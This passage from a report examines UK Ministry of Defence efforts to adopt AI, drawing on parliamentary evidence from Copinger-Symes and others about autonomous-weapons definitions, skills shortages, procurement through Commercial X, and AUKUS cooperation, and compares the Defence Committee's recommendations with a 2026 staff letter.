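Copinger-Symes made the same point from a soldier's perspective. He said that legal and ethical training starts on a recruit's first day, and that the only lesson a junior officer may not delegate is the one on the law of armed conflict. He added that "international humanitarian law does not ask us to lose". Troops on operations already learn from each mission, and he wanted that habit to spread to procurement at home. His remark about humanitarian law is a good answer to anyone who thinks the law prevents winning.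 It is less use to an operator who knows the law well but has seconds to decide whether a machine has identified a target correctly.

He also saw dealing with hostile groups that turn civilian technology into weapons as a competition (Q185). Lord Lisvane, the chairman, observed that a plutonium plant is visible from space, whereas someone could develop dangerous AI in a garage in Wimbledon. Copinger-Symes called the spread of such technology "profound" and described an endless contest in which each side finds new ways to hide and to detect the other. His job was to see that adversaries did not stay ahead. He had said earlier that existing defences would help against autonomous weapons, and that countering an autonomous weapon did not require another autonomous weapon (Q175). The committee was less confident, and concluded that the UK was not doing enough to counter enemy systems or to protect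 its own.

The committee and the government disagreed most sharply over new international rules. The committee called for swift agreement on an international instrument. It also asked the government to define "fully" autonomous weapons much as the US defines autonomous ones, as weapons that can find, choose and attack targets unaided after a person switches them on. The ministry rejected both proposals. It argued that existing law already prohibited irresponsible uses, and that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which might cover even systems whose users had switched off their autonomous functions. It also argued that adversaries would use such rules to constrain the UK while ignoring the rules themselves.

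In the April 2024 debate, Lisvane gave the response "two cheers". Browne compared regulating weapons without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret. Attlee sided with the ministry, arguing that a definition might leave out unforeseen developments. The Earl of Minto, answering for the government, said quick agreement on an instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries".

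In the same debate Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for Labour, urged the UK to agree a broad definition, or at least a framework, with its key allies. Minto's party lost power three months later. By then the UK had joined a consensus at the UN asking a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument by 2025, without deciding what kind of instrument. In September 2025, 42 states told that group they wanted "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Cove gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from JSP 936. That directive governs the ministry's own work, and Minto spoke for a previous government, so neither the directive nor his statement is good evidence of what British diplomats argued in the UN talks in 2026.

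## The pace of AI adoption: evidence to the House of Commons

On 19 March 2024 Copinger-Symes told MPs that defence was doing the right things to adopt AI, but not yet as quickly as he would like. He was giving evidence, again alongside James Cartlidge and Paul Lincoln, at the last hearing of the Defence Sub-Committee's inquiry. The full Defence Committee finished the inquiry after the July 2024 election and reported in January 2025. It agreed with much of his diagnosis but thought the Ministry of Defence had a long way to go. Question numbers below refer to the Commons hearing unless marked "Lords".

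### The "say-do gap"

Emma Lewell-Buck, the chair, opened by saying that earlier witnesses had alleged a "say-do gap" between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and what it delivered, and asked how the ministry measured success (Q91). Cartlidge answered that the most important measure was better military output. He gave the example of Wildcat helicopters at Yeovilton, where AI was helping with maintenance and the Navy could count how many more aircraft could fly. He admitted that measuring such gains across the whole department was not straightforward. Lincoln said the ministry had made substantial progress on the actions in its 2022 strategy (Q93).

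Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, had used the phrase a month earlier. His last job had been director general of joint force development, and he told the Defence Sub-Committee that he had left the ministry frustrated. He said people had learned the buzzwords and were sticking them like bumper stickers on programmes they already wanted. His staff had used simple machine learning to find out who was experimenting with what. In one headquarters they found two senior officers, who were friends, working on the same problem without knowing that the other was too. Stringer had been out of the ministry for two years and thought matters were improving, so his account is better evidence of how the gap arose than of its size in 2024.

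James Black of RAND Europe, a research organisation, explained at the same session why the ministry found progress hard to measure. It was comfortable counting money, people and activities, but less good at showing whether the work had the intended effect. In a project to recognise tanks in drone footage, for example, the ministry can easily report the budget, the number of trials and the finished prototype. It is harder to establish whether the project achieves its aim of helping soldiers find tanks sooner.

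### Speed against coherence

Sarah Atherton asked whether it was fair to describe defence AI as pockets of excellence without scale or cohesion (Q106). Copinger-Symes said this was not a bad description, and explained how the pockets form. To build something useful, a coder has to work alongside the soldier, sailor or intelligence analyst who will use it. Those users have urgent work, so they are tempted to buy their own cloud computing and tools, which he said happened a lot in defence. He described the difficulty as "a balance between moving quickly on your own and going a long way ...".

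In an invented example, ten units each need cloud computing. Each can buy its own in two months for £1 million, or wait 18 months for a shared service that costs £4 million in all. A unit with an urgent task will sensibly buy its own, but if all ten do so, defence pays £10 million instead of £4 million and has ten separate systems. If each system stores data in its own format, linking every pair directly could take 45 translators, whereas a common standard would need ten, one for each system.

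Copinger-Symes made the same point about data, saying that large organisations often discover they have bought the same dataset several times. Lincoln told the MPs that the ministry had "too many secret cloud capabilities" and was moving to a single one (Q128).

Copinger-Symes offered the Integration Design Authority as a remedy. Strategic Command was setting it up so that the forces would buy systems that connected, instead of separate platforms. Cartlidge described it as a "failsafe watchdog" in the new procurement system (Q115). The authority could tell a programme's team that the programme did not fit with the other services (Q122), or spot a use for AI that the team lacked the expertise to see (Q111).

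Simon Harwood of Leonardo UK, a defence company, had told the Defence Sub-Committee in February that the authority's work on standards was "a good first step", but he still wanted to know who was in charge of AI across the services. The authority deals mainly with coherence, and another check does not get a tool to an analyst any sooner. Units will therefore keep buying their own tools until the shared services are good and quick enough to be worth using. None of the three witnesses said whether the authority could stop a programme that ignored its advice.

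### Skills and careers

Atherton then asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up. "The easy answer is no," Copinger-Symes replied (Q107). He called the shortage a national and probably a western problem, and listed what the ministry was doing about it. People would be able to follow "zig-zag" careers, leaving the forces or the civil service for industry and coming back with new skills. The forces would also use more reservists, take on more apprentices and work more closely with universities. Many of these ideas came from the Haythornthwaite review, a 2023 study of how the armed forces attract and keep people.

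In September 2023 he had told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that many specialists would probably leave after five to seven years, and that he did not think this mattered (Lords Q168). He said the country would still benefit if they went to a defence company, a technology firm or an intelligence agency.

He is probably right about the country, but the ministry still has to replace the specialists who leave. A team of 100 specialists who stay six years on average needs about 17 recruits a year to keep its size, and each recruit needs time to learn the work and get security clearance. Lincoln had no figures with him on how many AI staff the ministry was losing.

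Independent witnesses supported the general idea of shorter careers. Stringer told the Commons inquiry that defence could not recruit people at 16 and expect them to spend 20 years on military pay becoming world experts. Simona Soare, a defence researcher at Lancaster University, suggested bringing in specialists from companies for four to six years. Her version has an advantage over his because someone else has already trained the recruits.

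Others were less hopeful. Harwood liked zig-zag careers but said earlier attempts had been difficult. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, wrote that few British computer science graduates went into defence. His postgraduates could find well-paid jobs in city centres and remain free to publish their research. According to the Defence Committee's report, many people who study or work on AI in Britain are foreign nationals, which can keep them off sensitive projects.

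Lincoln gave the evidence on pay, and his two statements are hard to reconcile. He told the Lords that the ministry might pay half the private-sector rate or less for some roles. Six months later he told MPs that a new pay framework offered broadly the median private-sector rate, with supplements of up to £18,000 (Q133). He may have been comparing ministry pay with the best AI jobs the first time and with ordinary digital jobs the second.

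Copinger-Symes was most enthusiastic about reservists. Some of them were cyber-security professionals who had left the Royal Signals years earlier to build a career, and some senior people gave their time for free (Q134–135). When Gavin Robinson asked how many regulars and reservists the forces retained specifically for cyber work, Copinger-Symes promised to supply the number (Q136). The committee concluded in 2025 that there was very little information on what AI skills the ministry believed it needed. The ministry had appointed a lead for AI talent and skills in June 2024, but was still writing its skills framework that December.

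### Where he expected results first

When Atherton asked what defence did well compared with its allies, Copinger-Symes said AI was most likely to have an early effect in intelligence analysis (Q108). He repeated a joke by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that the clue is in the name "artificial intelligence". Analysts have far more images, messages and signals than they can review, and software can sift them. He thought Britain's history in the field, going back to the Bletchley Park codebreakers, would help. He also said defence would have to become very good at cyber-security, because he saw the cyber threat growing daily.

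The prediction is plausible but difficult to check, as he acknowledged when he said that this work was not very visible to MPs. Stringer offered some support, saying that in 2018 and 2019 the intelligence agencies had been behind his own team in their thinking about data but had since moved much faster. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence put intelligence first among the four tasks of its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. That confirms the priority, but the ministry wrote of "establishing" systems to process intelligence quickly, which suggests that much of the work was still ahead.

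Copinger-Symes was more optimistic about culture. Mark Francois had reminded the panel that Alan Turing spent over a year fighting bureaucracy for the resources to break Enigma. He asked how the ministry could change faster (Q126). Copinger-Symes answered that software companies work in an "agile" way, starting small, learning from failure and expanding what succeeds. He said, as he had to the Lords, that troops on operations already learned this way. He added that nobody there cared about the rank of whoever had the good idea.

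He then himself asked why the rest of the organisation was taking so long to do the same. He treated the soldiers' habits as a reason for confidence, but they do not explain the delay. A patrol that chooses a bad route finds out the same day and can change it the next, whereas a procurement team may wait years to learn that it chose badly, and must satisfy contracts, spending approvals and security rules before it can change course. Cartlidge came closer to an explanation when he said that a live war puts constant pressure on everyone to upgrade, and that back-office work might not be under the same pressure (Q112).

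Neil Morphett of Lockheed Martin UK, another defence company, saw plenty of experiments but no clear route from them into front-line systems. Ideally, he said, the forces would send a new AI model to an aircraft over the network and have it flying the next morning. As things stood, he expected that in ten years people would be working from laptops around a command centre and emailing each other data files.

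### Small firms and secure data

Sir Jeremy Quin, a former defence procurement minister, said that the best AI ideas would probably come from a university or a tiny company, and that such companies found the ministry impossible to deal with (Q117). Copinger-Symes conceded that nobody on the panel thought defence was moving quickly enough for small companies. He was proud of Commercial X, a small team set up to buy digital technology faster, and said he would be surprised if many small firms did not find it helpful.

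His colleagues gave the figures. Lincoln had told the Lords that Commercial X had cut the average time to sign a contract from about 240 days to 120 (Lords Q167). Cartlidge said that a company that won a contract could then receive further work, up to £50 million, without repeating the full process.

The wait for a contract can decide whether a start-up survives. Soare said a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to stay afloat, so a 240-day wait costs it about £200,000 and a 120-day wait about £100,000. Palantir, a large American software company, found Commercial X "less risk-averse", and Faculty AI, a British one, called it a "welcome innovation". The Defence Committee wanted the ministry to apply its lessons when buying AI. The evidence supports Copinger-Symes on Commercial X, but faster contracts do not guarantee that the forces will use what they buy. The committee found that the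 ministry was good at supporting prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment in service.

Access to data was a bigger problem. Companies that work on secret material need specially secured rooms, which small firms often cannot afford. Atherton asked whether the ministry could offer a shared room (Q131). Copinger-Symes said it could in theory and already did to some extent, with outside developers coming in to work on defence systems. For this to happen on a larger scale, firms would need the right clearances and a secure connection to a secret cloud. He also thought companies could do much of the work on less sensitive data.

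Lincoln said the ministry was providing developers with more than 60 datasets, totalling about a petabyte (Q127). But Faculty AI had told the inquiry that certifying a small company's computers was "a key blocker" even for moderately sensitive data. That limits Copinger-Symes's workaround, because "Official-Sensitive", the level he had in mind for much of this work, is itself restricted.

### Allies and the P-8 aircraft

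AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines and its second covers advanced technology, including AI. Copinger-Symes told Jesse Norman that the head of the Defence AI Centre led the second pillar's AI work (Q138). The most obvious use was hunting submarines, in which software searches a very large amount of ocean data for a few faint traces (Q139).

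Norman asked whether the three countries wanted one set of standards or merely AI systems that could work together (Q141). Cartlidge gave the example of the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft that he believed all three flew. They were testing a shared AI framework for it. Copinger-Symes took up the example, which the committee's report later wrongly credited to him. He said the right method was to solve one real problem and extend the solution, instead of laying foundations for their own sake.

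He compared common data standards, data architectures and cloud designs to rail tracks, on which each country can run its own trains as long as the gauge is the same. If the P-8 crews agree how to record a sonar contact, for instance, each country can write its own software to analyse it. He wanted the AUKUS standards to match those of NATO, so that Britain would not have to build for two sets of allies (Q142). He said the standards were not all in place yet.

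Morphett agreed with the principle. He said Britain had a history of designing its own platforms and later adopting its allies' standards, so it would do better to agree on common designs early. He thought there were too few multilateral discussions. The trade association techUK said its members could not find a "centre of gravity" for AI work in the British part of AUKUS, although Copinger-Symes had said who led it.

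In April 2025 the Defence Committee opened an inquiry into AUKUS. It asked, among other things, whether the second pillar's scope, funding, objectives and delivery were clear enough (BATTLESPACE Updates, *Parliamentary Questions*, 2025).

### The committee's recommendations and what followed

The Defence Committee agreed that there was a say-do gap. It wrote that the ministry still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest", and that the 2022 strategy had the right ambitions but no clear plan for meeting them. It quoted Copinger-Symes on the difference between moving quickly alone and going a long way together, then concluded that responsibility for AI was spread too widely. The head of the Defence AI Centre held one-star rank, the lowest of the senior ranks, which limited the centre's influence over the services.

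The Defence Committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The ministry's later commitments are a more practical test of which recommendations it adopted, so the table compares the main recommendations with the letter that the Defence Secretary and other defence leaders sent to all staff in June 2026.

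| Committee's recommendation, January 2025 | Commitment in the letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a clear action plan with measures of success | Each area of defence will write a detailed plan |
| Make the Chief of the Defence Staff responsible for transformation, including AI | He signed the letter with four others, but it names no single lead |
| Create a fund to expand successful prototypes | A "clear pipeline" from local experiments to wider use, but no fund |
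| Work out which AI skills are missing | Update the skills framework and describe the future workforce |
| Help experts move between defence and civilian jobs | Propose secondments to industry, universities and allied programmes |
| Teach more about AI in military education | Revise courses to cover leading AI-enabled operations |
| Make it easier for small firms to compete | "Look to create" a faster way of buying, with less friction for British small firms |
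| Integrate AI research with AUKUS partners | Compare programmes with allies' and look for shared trials |

The overlap shows that several of the remedies Copinger-Symes described in 2024 were still plans two years later. It does not prove that MPs persuaded the ministry, because the letter does not mention the committee. Lincoln had told the MPs that the ministry was working towards AI readiness by 2025, which he defined as the point when AI could move from niche to widespread use (Q109). In June 2026 the ministry's leaders were still asking staff to move on from "scepticism and occasional use of AI".

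The Ministry of Defence summarised the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 as finding that innovations in AI and digital warfare would be key to making the forces stronger and safer. The 2026 letter gave the review's call for urgent action as the reason for the taskforce. Each organisation in the ministry has also nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, in response to the ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI rather than the review.

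Nobody has a reliable figure for AI spending that later years can be compared with. In February 2024 Derek Twigg MP said a parliamentary answer had shown that the ministry did not know how much it spent on AI. Morphett suspected that the ministry could not separate spending on AI from spending on other software. Soare's team estimated that British funding for defence AI was approaching £1 billion, but did not say over what period. Two consultancies, KBR and Frazer-Nash, valued the whole UK military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023. The 2026 letter gives no spending figure.

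The ministry also has gaps in its knowledge of how its own staff use AI. In November, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request showed the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to check what the software produces. This finding concerns office work rather than weapons or intelligence, but office work is where the ministry could most easily count how many people use AI and what they use it for.
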